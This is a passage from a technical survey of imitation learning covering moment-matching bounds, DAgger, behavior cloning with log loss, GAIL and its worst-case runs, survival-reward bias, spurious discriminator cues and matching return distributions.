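In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the model with only general features sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model with a term for each road corrected the error by learning a large positive reward for the gated segment. Nobody had to know about the gate, but with a term for each road, the worldwide model needed 360 million parameters.

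The Google Maps team also had trouble with maximum entropy itself. The sum $Z(\theta)$ runs over all routes, including those that go round in circles, and it can grow without limit when the penalty for driving is almost zero. The team saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards approached zero, and had to manage them with careful starting values and stopping rules.

The terms for single roads improved the model's best guess but made its distribution over routes much worse. The negative log-likelihood of real routes, where lower is better, rose from 4.4 to 26.7. Google Maps serves only the highest-reward route, so its users would hardly notice, but anyone sampling routes from the model would. Adding a neural network over the general features lowered the negative log-likelihood to 2.9 and raised exact matches to 50.1%.

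## Moment matching and errors that build up over time

Feature matching constrains only the features the designer listed. An alternative is to search a large class of functions for the one that currently best separates the learner from the expert, then train the learner to reduce that difference. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats imitation learning as a game of this kind. One player picks a policy, and the other picks a discriminator $f$, a function of states and actions, to make the gap between learner and expert as large as possible. The gap is zero when the learner copies the expert perfectly. Matching feature expectations is the special case in which the discriminator must be a weighted sum of listed features.

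Many algorithms solve some version of this game. Swamy and colleagues show that the algorithms' worst-case guarantees depend on what $f$ represents and on whether the states come from the expert's runs or the learner's.

### Deriving the imitation gap in different ways

Let a run have $T$ steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. The most direct approach compares rewards:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) \;\le\; \sup_{f\in\mathcal F_r}\Big(\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

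This holds if the class $\mathcal F_r$ contains $-r$, the true reward with its sign flipped. Averages like these are called *reward moments*. The first average requires running the learner in the real environment or a simulator.

The other approaches use *Q-values*. $Q^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $t$ to the end if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. $V^\pi_t(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi_t(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi$ would take in $s$, so $Q-V$ is the change in expected total reward from taking $a$ instead of following $\pi$ at step $t$.

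Suppose the expert drives for the first $t$ steps and the learner finishes the run, and let $J_t$ be the expected return. Then $J_0$ is the learner's return and $J_T$ the expert's. The only difference between $J_t$ and $J_{t-1}$ is who acts at step $t$, since the expert drives up to that point in both cases and the learner drives afterwards. Adding up these differences gives the *performance difference lemma*:

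$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_t-J_{t-1}\big)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Q^{\pi}_t(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi}_t(s_t)\big].$$

Nobody knows $Q^\pi$, so a discriminator $f$ takes its place. Let $\bar f_\pi(s)$ be the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_Q}\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\bar f_{\pi}(s_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

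These are *off-policy Q moments*. Every state comes from the expert's runs, so recorded demonstrations are enough.

If the learner drives first and the expert finishes, the same argument gives *on-policy Q moments*:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_{Q_E}}\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(s_t,a_t)-\bar f_{\pi_E}(s_t)\big].$$

Now the states are those the learner visits, and the last term depends on what the expert would do in them, so estimating it requires an expert who can answer queries.

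Let ε be the average difference per step that the best discriminator can still find, as a fraction of the largest difference possible. Rewards can differ by at most 2 per step, so the imitation gap over a run of $T$ steps is at most $2\varepsilon T$. Q-values cover the rest of the run and can differ by up to $2T$, so the bound becomes $2\varepsilon T^2$. For on-policy Q moments, the largest difference is $H$, the most that one action can change the return if the expert takes over afterwards, so the bound is $\varepsilon HT$. Swamy and colleagues call $H$ the recoverability constant.

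| What the learner matches | What it needs | Upper bound on the gap | Worst case known to occur | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Recorded data and access to the environment | order εT | order εT | Feature matching, GAIL |
| Off-policy Q moments | Recorded data only | order εT² | order εT² | Behavior cloning |
| On-policy Q moments | Access to the environment and an expert who answers queries | order εHT | order εT | DAgger |

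Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Reward matching poses a harder search problem than matching Q-values, although it looks like the best option in the table. With two actions at each of 20 steps, and a different state after every sequence of actions, there are about a million complete runs to search for reward matching, while matching Q-values involves only 40 separate choices.

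### CLIFF and LOOP

Swamy and colleagues use two small environments to show where the bounds come from. In CLIFF, one action drops the agent into a state it can never leave. The agent receives a reward of -1 for taking that action and for every later step in that state. The expert never takes the action and has a return of 0.

Let $T$ be 100, and suppose a learner takes the fatal action with probability 10% at the first step and never at later steps. Averaged over the 100 steps, its error on the expert's states is 0.1%, so its accuracy on held-out demonstrations would be 99.9%. But when the learner acts for itself, a tenth of its runs each incur a loss of 100, so the imitation gap is 10, which is $\varepsilon T^2$ for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If runs were twice as long, the same average error would allow a 20% chance of taking the fatal action at the first step, and the gap would be 40.

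This learner is easy to distinguish from the expert with a reward discriminator, because the learner is penalized on a tenth of all steps and the expert on none. The average difference in rewards would drop to 0.001 only if the learner fell in just one run in a thousand. Its gap would then be 0.1, or $\varepsilon T$.

In LOOP, the goal is to stay in state $s_1$, and the expert never visits $s_2$. Suppose the agent can move to either state at each step, each step in $s_2$ carries a penalty of 1, and the learner slips into $s_2$ with probability 10% at the first step. No demonstration covers $s_2$, so two learners can have the same score on the demonstrations but behave differently there. A learner that goes straight back to $s_1$ has a gap of 0.1, while one that stays in $s_2$ is penalized for 99 steps and has a gap of 9.9.

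An expert who answers queries could fix the problem in LOOP by telling the learner to go back. The expert loses only one step to a wrong action, so $H = 1$ and the on-policy bound is of order $\varepsilon T$. At the bottom of CLIFF, neither the expert nor the learner can recover, so $H$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is again of order $\varepsilon T^2$.

Swamy and colleagues make the same point with a simpler environment, in which a wrong action puts the learner permanently in a bad state where only one action is available. A learner with a 0.1% chance of error at each step loses about 4.8 over 100 steps, and no advice given in the bad state can help. For the loss to grow only linearly here, the error rate has to shrink in proportion to $1/T$. Reward matching measures the damage correctly, but the learner still has to become that accurate.

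All these bounds concern the expected return, so a learner that lost exactly 10 on every run of CLIFF would have the same gap as the one that falls in a tenth of its runs.

### Do trained learners fall off?

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tested this in a racing game where the car can fall off a track floating in space. A linear controller learned to imitate a human player's steering from the screen image. Training on more of the human's laps didn't make the car fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

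Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains a policy on demonstrations and then lets that policy drive. The expert gives the right action for every state the policy reached, and DAgger adds these answers to the data and trains again. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

They found a similar failure in Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance, so no demonstration showed Mario right up against one. The cloned player often got stuck there, while DAgger's player learned to get free. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents DAgger as a remedy for this kind of covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the training data and those a learner reaches by itself.

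Ordinary training found bad matches in these experiments, but it doesn't always do so. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ran plain behavior cloning on seven common control benchmarks, with 25 expert runs each. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, it averaged 4,605 points against the expert's 4,487. It did clearly worse on only one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, where it averaged 3,353 against 4,186 and scores varied widely. They conclude that because the learner's policy class can represent the expert, the benchmarks are too easy to show the errors that practitioners see on real robots.

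Querying the expert doesn't help if the learner matches the wrong moment. In a toy drone task by Swamy and colleagues, the expert avoids trees by swerving left on some runs and right on others. A learner that matches the average action flies into the tree. DAgger, which queries the expert for corrections, crashed too because it also averaged left and right. A version that matched a moment for swerving in either direction flew through the forest.

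### Learners that copy themselves

Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns when to brake at a yellow light. An expert who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. A cloned driver that relies on this cue does well on recorded data. But if it brakes by mistake, its own braking becomes a cue to keep braking. Engineers have reported this *latching effect* with steering, braking and acceleration.

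Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, trace latching to a mistake in inference. Their example has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it, while the learner has only a noisy signal after each pull of whether that lever was correct.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each wrong one 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 40% of the time. The learner pulls lever 3 at random and gets a negative signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that lever 3 is correct should fall from 20% to

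$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+4\times0.6}\approx 14\%.$$

An off-policy learner has only seen histories in which the expert did the pulling, so it treats its own random pull as the expert's. It therefore also multiplies by the probability that the expert would pull lever 3:

$$\frac{0.9\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4+4\times0.025\times0.6}\approx 86\%.$$

Lever 3's probability rises even though the evidence was negative, because each further pull multiplies its odds against each other lever by 36, while a negative signal divides them by only 1.5.

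In Swamy and colleagues' tests, an off-policy learner could get stuck on its first lever and succeed only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. Small changes in the noise could switch the off-policy learner from success to failure. The off-policy learner also did better with an expert who made more mistakes, whose choice of lever is weaker evidence. If the expert in the example were right only half the time, each pull would multiply the odds by 4 instead of 36.

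Both learners in this test applied Bayes' rule exactly, so the result shows what an ideal off-policy learner would do. Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on HalfCheetah and Ant, where the expert knew the target speed but the learner did not. Giving behavior cloning the last five steps of history lowered its average return, while DAgger's return did not fall sharply with the same history. Each method had only four training runs, but the direction of the difference agrees with the theory.

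The theory concerns the average gap per step as runs become very long. For on-policy methods, this gap depends only on the errors that remain late in the run. The off-policy bound contains the sum of all errors, including the earliest. In some problems this bound is tight, and the gap never closes even when the learner's measured error falls to zero.

### When behavior cloning avoids the horizon penalty

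Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the $\varepsilon T^2$ result gave too pessimistic a view of learning from recordings alone. For over a decade, it had suggested that this was fundamentally worse than learning with an expert available to consult. The paper analyzes behavior cloning with the *log loss*, which is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$ that the expert took in state $s$. Language models are trained to predict text with the same loss. Summed over a run, it equals minus the log of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits whole trajectories.

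Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state, and let ρ be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once during a run. Both pass through the same states until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. We can therefore measure ρ on the expert's runs and apply it to the learner's runs without an extra factor of $T$. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$, the range of the total reward, so the imitation gap is at most $R\rho$.

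In CLIFF, ρ is 10% and $R$ is 100, which gives a gap of at most 10. That is exactly what the learner lost, so the new argument doesn't make falling any cheaper. What it changes is how many demonstrations the learner needs to make falls rare. Earlier analyses bounded the error *per step* after $n$ demonstrations, and then multiplied by $T$. Foster and colleagues bound the error *per run*. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

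$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner loses at most 14% of the reward range, whether a run has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If the range itself grows with $T$, the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically.

The result holds only if the expert is among the available policies and the policy shares its parameters across steps, as nearly all neural networks do. With separate parameters for each step, the number of possible policies grows so fast that the extra factor of $T$ comes back. If the expert acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$ in the worst case.

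Under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better across all policy classes, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. But Foster and colleagues also construct problems where queries help a lot. In one, the expert's first move is random in a complicated way, and the correct second move is easy to learn. Behavior cloning has to learn the complicated first move, while DAgger can skip it and learn to correct a wrong first move.

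Foster and colleagues found that longer runs didn't noticeably increase the gap in experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. The gap did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences required a more complex expert.

### When no available policy equals the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the learner with five levers, because no policy available to it can act on knowledge it lacks. It also doesn't cover a small language model trained to imitate a larger one that it can't fully represent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case. They measure how far apart two distributions over trajectories are with the squared Hellinger distance,

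$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. With unlimited data, an ideal method would get as close to the expert as the best available policy does. An actual method may end up $C$ times as far away in squared distance.

For the log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and in bad cases it is infinite. For an example of the infinite case, suppose the expert on the ten-step machine alternates between A and B in 99% of runs and plays ten A's in the other 1%. The learner can choose between only two policies. One always alternates, which matches the expert in 99% of runs and never breaks the machine. The other tosses a coin at every step, which breaks the machine in 5.5% of runs. Once a single run of ten A's appears in the data, the alternating policy has infinite log loss because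 it gives that run probability zero, so training picks the coin-tossing policy.

Smoothing can prevent the infinite case if the learner has access to the expert's probabilities, as it may when a small model learns from a larger one, but it doesn't remove the factor of $T$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective made of separate losses for each step can leave a factor of order $T$, however much data there is. In the example used in their proof, though, the best available policy is only $2^{-T}$ away from the expert, so even $T$ times that distance is tiny for long runs. The evidence against the log loss is stronger. With that loss, the best policy can have a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert while training produces one at about $\varepsilon^2T$, until the distance reaches a constant size.

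The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth. The ρ-estimator compares the probabilities that candidate policies assign to whole trajectories, and limits how much any one trajectory can count. It keeps $C$ constant at any length, so errors don't have to build up merely because the learner can't represent the expert. But it has to search over pairs of policies, which makes it impractical for large models.

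A faster method is unlikely to do as well in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ constant or nearly constant, even for a simple class of sequence models. Their proof doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for which $C$ grows like $\sqrt T$. For sequences with only two possible tokens, they give an algorithm that learns $K$ steps at a time and reduces $C$ from about $T$ to $T/K$, but its running time and the data it needs rise steeply with $K$.

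## Adversarial imitation on simulated robots and its worst runs

The reward-matching game in the last section needs a player to search for the function that best separates the learner from the expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a neural network as that player. Ho and Ermon took the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy replaces the image generator, and the discriminator classifies state-action pairs as the learner's or the expert's.

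### Objective and training loop

The discriminator's output $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. Write $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\pi_E}$ for the shares of their visits that learner and expert make to each pair. GAIL solves

$$\min_{\pi}\Big\{-\lambda H(\pi)+\max_{D}\sum_{s,a}\big[d^{\pi}\log D+d^{\pi_E}\log(1-D)\big]\Big\}.$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how much randomness counts in the policy's favor. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on every task except a reaching arm. Training repeats three steps:

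1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these pairs from the expert's a little better.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost, and limit how far the policy can move in one step.

Suppose the discriminator could be any function at all. Each term of the sum is then largest at

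$$D^*=\frac{d^{\pi}}{d^{\pi}+d^{\pi_E}}.$$

If we substitute this, set λ to 0 and write $m$ for the average of the two distributions, the objective becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi_E}\,\|\,m)-2\log 2.$$

Both KL terms are zero only when the distributions are identical. So with a perfect discriminator, the learner must reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly, and the discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere.

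In practice there are only a few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon point out that matching a small sample exactly would be useless in a large environment, because the learner could never enter a state missing from the demonstrations. A network of limited size smooths over these gaps, but it also misses some real differences.

GAIL worked well on average. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks, and it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated walking body, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavior cloning stayed below 60%. Part of that lead comes from the test, because Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) notes that behavior cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories.

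### The worst tenth of runs

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) looked at the runs that go badly. They trained GAIL on five of the tasks, using the same number of iterations as Ho and Ermon had used and the numbers of demonstrations that had given the best results. Then they scored 50 runs of each policy by the task's true cost. They also trained their own variant, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), which penalizes runs with a high cost.

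The table gives CVaR for the worst tenth of runs, next to the average costs that Ho and Ermon published for the same amounts of data. Cost is the negative of the return, so lower is better.

| Task | Average, expert | Average, GAIL | Worst tenth, expert | Worst tenth, GAIL | Worst tenth, RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | −9,575 | −10,362 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |
| Hopper | −3,571 | −3,561 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
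| HalfCheetah | −4,463 | −4,840 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −6,717 | −6,832 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Reacher | 4.09 | 8.25 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |

GAIL's worst runs were worse than the expert's on four tasks, but better by about 1,000 on Walker. The worst tenth of 50 runs is only five runs, so one or two falls can change these figures a lot. On Walker, the cost that a tenth of runs exceeded was similar for the expert (−5,403) and GAIL (−5,314), so the whole difference comes from those five runs.

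### Were the averages really matched?

The table's averages and tails come from different papers and are inconsistent with each other, so the Humanoid row is not reliable evidence that a policy can match a target score and still behave badly. In that row, GAIL's average is 8% better than the expert's, and its worst tenth is 72% worse. Santara and colleagues published only training curves for average cost, not a table.

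The spread of the runs shows that the two sets of GAIL results conflict. If the worst tenth of runs is a distance $x$ from the average, the standard deviation must be at least $x/3$. On Hopper, the worst tenth of Santara and colleagues' GAIL runs is 2,213 away from Ho and Ermon's average, which would require a standard deviation of at least 738, but Ho and Ermon reported 3. On Humanoid, the standard deviation would have to be at least about 3,000, and they reported 61. Their standard deviations for HalfCheetah and Walker are also too small. So the GAIL policies that Santara and colleagues scored did not behave like Ho and Ermon's, and they may well have been worse on average too.

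The two papers report different HalfCheetah figures even for the expert, although Santara and colleagues used the expert policies that Ho and Ermon had released. This suggests that the two teams also measured runs differently. On Reacher, GAIL's average cost was about twice the expert's. None of the five tasks therefore establishes that GAIL matched the expert's average but had a worse tail.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code, but their worst runs were not as bad. This didn't surprise them, because these simulators are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policy. They also noticed that one of RAIL's published gradients is a single number, which looks like a mistake.

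Lacotte and colleagues added noise in their own tests. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a fifth of the pushes in one direction had a random strength of up to eight times the normal force. Over the last 100 policies of each training run, GAIL fell short of the expert by 11% on average and by 63% in the worst 30% of runs. GAIL therefore had a real problem in its worst runs, but it did not match the expert on average either. With noisy rewards, the shortfalls were 11% and 12% on Hopper and 14% and 17% on Walker, so the shortfall in the worst runs was only slightly larger than the average one.

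The closest example of equal averages with a worse tail comes from the ten best of those 100 CartPole policies. GAIL's cost averaged −326 overall and −258 in its worst 30% of runs, while a risk-sensitive version's averaged −325 and −278 (lower is better). However, Lacotte and colleagues chose the best ten separately for each measure, so the policies with these overall averages may not be the ones with these tails.

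### Putting the tail into the objective

RAIL adds a term to GAIL's objective. Let $C$ be the cost of a run and α the fraction of worst runs that matter, here one tenth. The new term is a weight times

$$\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The expression is smallest when ν is the cost that a tenth of runs exceed, and it then equals the average cost of the worst tenth. For the ten-step machine's learner Y, which tosses a coin at every step, ν is 7 and the expression is $7+10\times 68/1{,}024\approx 7.7$, as before. RAIL adjusts ν by gradient descent during training. Only runs that cost more than ν affect how this term changes the policy.

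The learner isn't given the true cost, so $C$ comes from the discriminator. The term can reduce the true risk only if the discriminator assigns high costs to runs whose true cost is high. It mostly seems to have done so in the tests, since RAIL's worst tenth of runs was better than GAIL's on all five tasks. But RAIL also had a tuning advantage, because Santara and colleagues chose the term's weight for each task after a coarse search and left GAIL at its original settings.

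RAIL lowers the tail cost as far as it can, whatever the expert's own tail looks like. On Hopper it ended up well below the expert. Lacotte and colleagues wanted the learner to be at least as safe as the expert, so they compare tail with tail:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\sup_{f}\;\mathbb E[C_f^{\pi}]-\mathbb E[C_f^{\pi_E}]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C_f^{\pi}]-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C_f^{\pi_E}]\big).$$

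Here $f$ is the discriminator's cost function, and λ now weights the tail. Lacotte and colleagues also include an entropy term and a penalty on $f$. One version of their algorithm uses the same divergence as GAIL to measure the mismatch, and another uses Wasserstein distance.

On CartPole, the worst 30% of runs over the last 100 policies averaged −208 for the first version, −163 for RAIL and −109 for GAIL, compared with −294 for the expert. The Wasserstein version reached only −59, perhaps because its small network had tightly limited weights. Most of the first version's advantages over RAIL were within the margin of error unless measured on only the ten best policies.

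Matching tails needs more data, because only the bad runs show what they look like. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert runs for every task, while GAIL had needed at most 25 on Hopper and Walker. They also had to search over values of λ.

They prove that plain occupancy matching can't replace this. Even when the occupancy measures of learner and expert are within a Wasserstein distance δ, their CVaRs can differ by δ/α or more. For example, take α = 0.1 and suppose a learner copies the expert except that one run in ten costs 10δ extra. Its average cost rises by δ, but the average over its worst tenth of runs can rise by 10δ. The theorem matters for near matches, since exactly matching a memoryless expert's occupancy measure gives the same policy and therefore the same tail of costs.

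Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the standard objective imitates the expert's average performance but not the expert's attitude to risk. New guarantees still concern averages. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a regularized version of the imitation gap shrinks like $1/K+1/N$, where $K$ is the number of practice runs and $N$ the number of demonstrations. Even matching CVaR constrains only one number about the tail of the return distribution, while matching every quantile would fix the distribution's whole shape.

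### Rewards for staying alive

With $\log D$ as the cost, the learner's reward at each step is $-\log D$, which is always positive because $D$ is below 1. Many simulated runs end early, when the robot falls over or finishes the task, and the learner earns nothing after that. Every extra step therefore adds reward, whatever the learner does in it.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A discriminator trained on these two paths gives a reward of about 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal, and close to 0 for stepping back. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the total reward is 2.44 for the looping path and 1.78 for the expert's.

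An exact match doesn't fix this. When the learner copies the expert perfectly, $D$ is ½ on both of the expert's moves and each earns 0.69. The direct route then earns 1.38, while a detour through state 1 earns 2.04 even if the step back earns nothing, so the learner can raise its score by departing from the expert's behavior. The proof that a perfect discriminator forces a match doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the discriminator also sets the reward after the end of a run, but ordinary implementations fix that reward at zero.

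Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of ½ on Hopper, a task where a one-legged robot has to stay upright. The learner saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavior cloning. Some of GAIL's success on such tasks may come from the positive sign of its reward rather than from imitation. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

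The remedy is to treat "the run is over" as a state the discriminator can score. If the expert usually finishes early, being finished earns a reward too. In the example above, a learner that has matched the expert then earns 0.69 at every step, before and after reaching the goal, so a detour gains nothing and loses the reward for one step. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human.

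The reward can also be biased in the opposite direction, toward ending runs early. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, train simulated drivers with a reward that can be positive or negative but is usually negative, because the discriminator is usually right. A run ends when a car crashes or leaves the road, so the reward favors crashing as soon as possible. A more accurate discriminator lowers the rewards and strengthens this incentive. Earlier work added a constant of 5 to the reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues adjust the constant after each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen value.

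*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the original problem in robot manipulation, where agents given positive rewards keep the episode going and never complete the task. The paper's fix is to shift all rewards below zero. Both fixes build in whether long runs are good, which the learner should have learned from the demonstrations.

Benchmarks can hide the problem by fixing the length of each run. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) followed common practice and made every simulated robot run last 1,000 steps, so no policy could gain by ending a run early or late. They didn't fix the run length for a set of small arcade games because doing so made performance much worse.

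### Clues that have nothing to do with the task

As a learner improves, any remaining difference becomes more useful to the discriminator for telling it from the expert. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this with simulated robot arms that learn from camera images. The learner can't change some of the differences, such as the starting positions of objects. If the discriminator relies on those, the reward it gives no longer depends on how well the arm does the task.

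A version of GAIL that cuts runs short when they start to look successful learned to lift a red block well with a simulated arm, using 100 human demonstrations. With two more blocks on the table, the same version scored only about 30 out of 200. The discriminators had reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations.

Two further tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when training runs started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator couldn't use those positions to tell the learner from the demonstrators. And when Żołna and colleagues showed the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, it classified them as the learner's work, because it had learned to recognize particular recordings rather than good lifting.

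TRAIL, the proposed remedy, uses examples that contain no information about the task, such as the first ten frames of each run. If the discriminator can tell the expert's opening frames from the learner's, it must be using an irrelevant clue, so training pushes it to ignore the difference. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks, but its score fell to about 10 without random changes to the images, such as crops and altered brightness.

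TRAIL requires someone to know which frames are uninformative. This is easy when every run starts with an idle arm, but Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no such frames. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead adds a penalty meant to make the discriminator rely only on features whose link with expert behavior is stable.

### Discriminators that are too small

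A discriminator can also miss differences that do matter. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a discriminator with $p$ adjustable parameters can't reliably distinguish a rich distribution from a short list of samples that the generator has memorized.

The argument counts discriminators. Take $m$ random samples from the real distribution, and let the generator do nothing but repeat them. For any one discriminator, the average output on the list differs from the true average by more than ε with a probability of roughly $e^{-\varepsilon^2 m}$. A network with $p$ parameters has roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^p$ settings that differ enough to matter. So the chance that any of them detects the trick is tiny once

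$$m\;\gtrsim\;\frac{p\,\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Showing the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

The theorem is a more serious worry for image generators than for simple robots such as Hopper. Ho and Ermon's discriminator for Hopper has about 11,700 parameters. With ε = 0.1, and leaving out the logarithm and constants, the theorem gives a list of over a million state-action pairs, which could cover Hopper fairly well. A list of that length would cover very little of the range of natural images, where the number of distinct kinds of example may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. An image generator can also output any list of images, while a policy has to get from one state to the next in a way the physics allows.

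It is also only an existence proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, restates a related result from the same paper and notes that the result doesn't show whether gradient training finds the equilibrium or whether the samples cover all modes of the data. For images, there is some evidence that training does produce too little variety. Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment by Arora and Zhang that confirmed the problem.

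As a partial remedy, Arora and colleagues trained five generators against five discriminators. On a standard set of small images, this raised a common quality score from 7.16 to 7.72. A single pair of networks with about the same total size scored 7.34, and real images score 11.24. Some of the networks tended to drop out during training, so the team added a penalty to keep them all in use.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, limiting the discriminator has a moment-matching effect. Practical GAIL therefore falls somewhere between matching a list of features and matching the whole occupancy measure. The discriminator learns its own features, but the policy can still differ from the expert in ways the discriminator can't represent, just as Abbeel and Ng's driver could differ in features that weren't listed.

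Such differences may appear when an expert does the same task in several ways. A perfect discriminator would force the learner to copy them all, but the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says a key limitation of GAIL is that it can't handle such demonstrations. Weak discriminators may contribute, as may the unstable training that the survey also describes. However, Kostrikov and colleagues' method did learn from varied human demonstrations on the robot arm.

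## Matching the whole distribution of returns

Lazzati and Metelli go further than RAIL's single tail measure and train the learner to reproduce the expert's entire return distribution, as closely as possible in Wasserstein distance:

$$\min_{\pi}\; W\big(\eta_{\pi},\,\eta_{\pi_E}\big).$$

The learner knows the reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, so it could maximize average return without imitating the expert. Imitation makes sense when the expert gives up some average return for predictability, as an investor or a driver might, and nobody has specified how much return to give up.

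If the Wasserstein distance between two return distributions is at most ε, their means differ by at most ε, their variances by at most $4H\varepsilon$, and their CVaRs at any level α by at most ε/α. Matching the whole distribution therefore limits the CVaR difference at every level, but the bound is looser for rarer tails, where α is smaller.

### Three steps are enough to go wrong

Lazzati and Metelli's counterexample has three steps. In the first, the environment sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. One room gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Both lead to the same final room, where the agent can take or decline a reward of 1. The expert takes it only if the earlier room gave 0, so its return is exactly 1 in every run.

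A memoryless policy can't do this, because the final room looks the same either way. Suppose it takes the reward there with probability $q$. Its return is then 1 in half of all runs, 2 with probability $q/2$ and 0 with probability $(1-q)/2$. To turn this into the expert's distribution, half of the probability has to move a distance of 1:

$$W=\frac{q}{2}\cdot 1+\frac{1-q}{2}\cdot 1=\frac12 .$$

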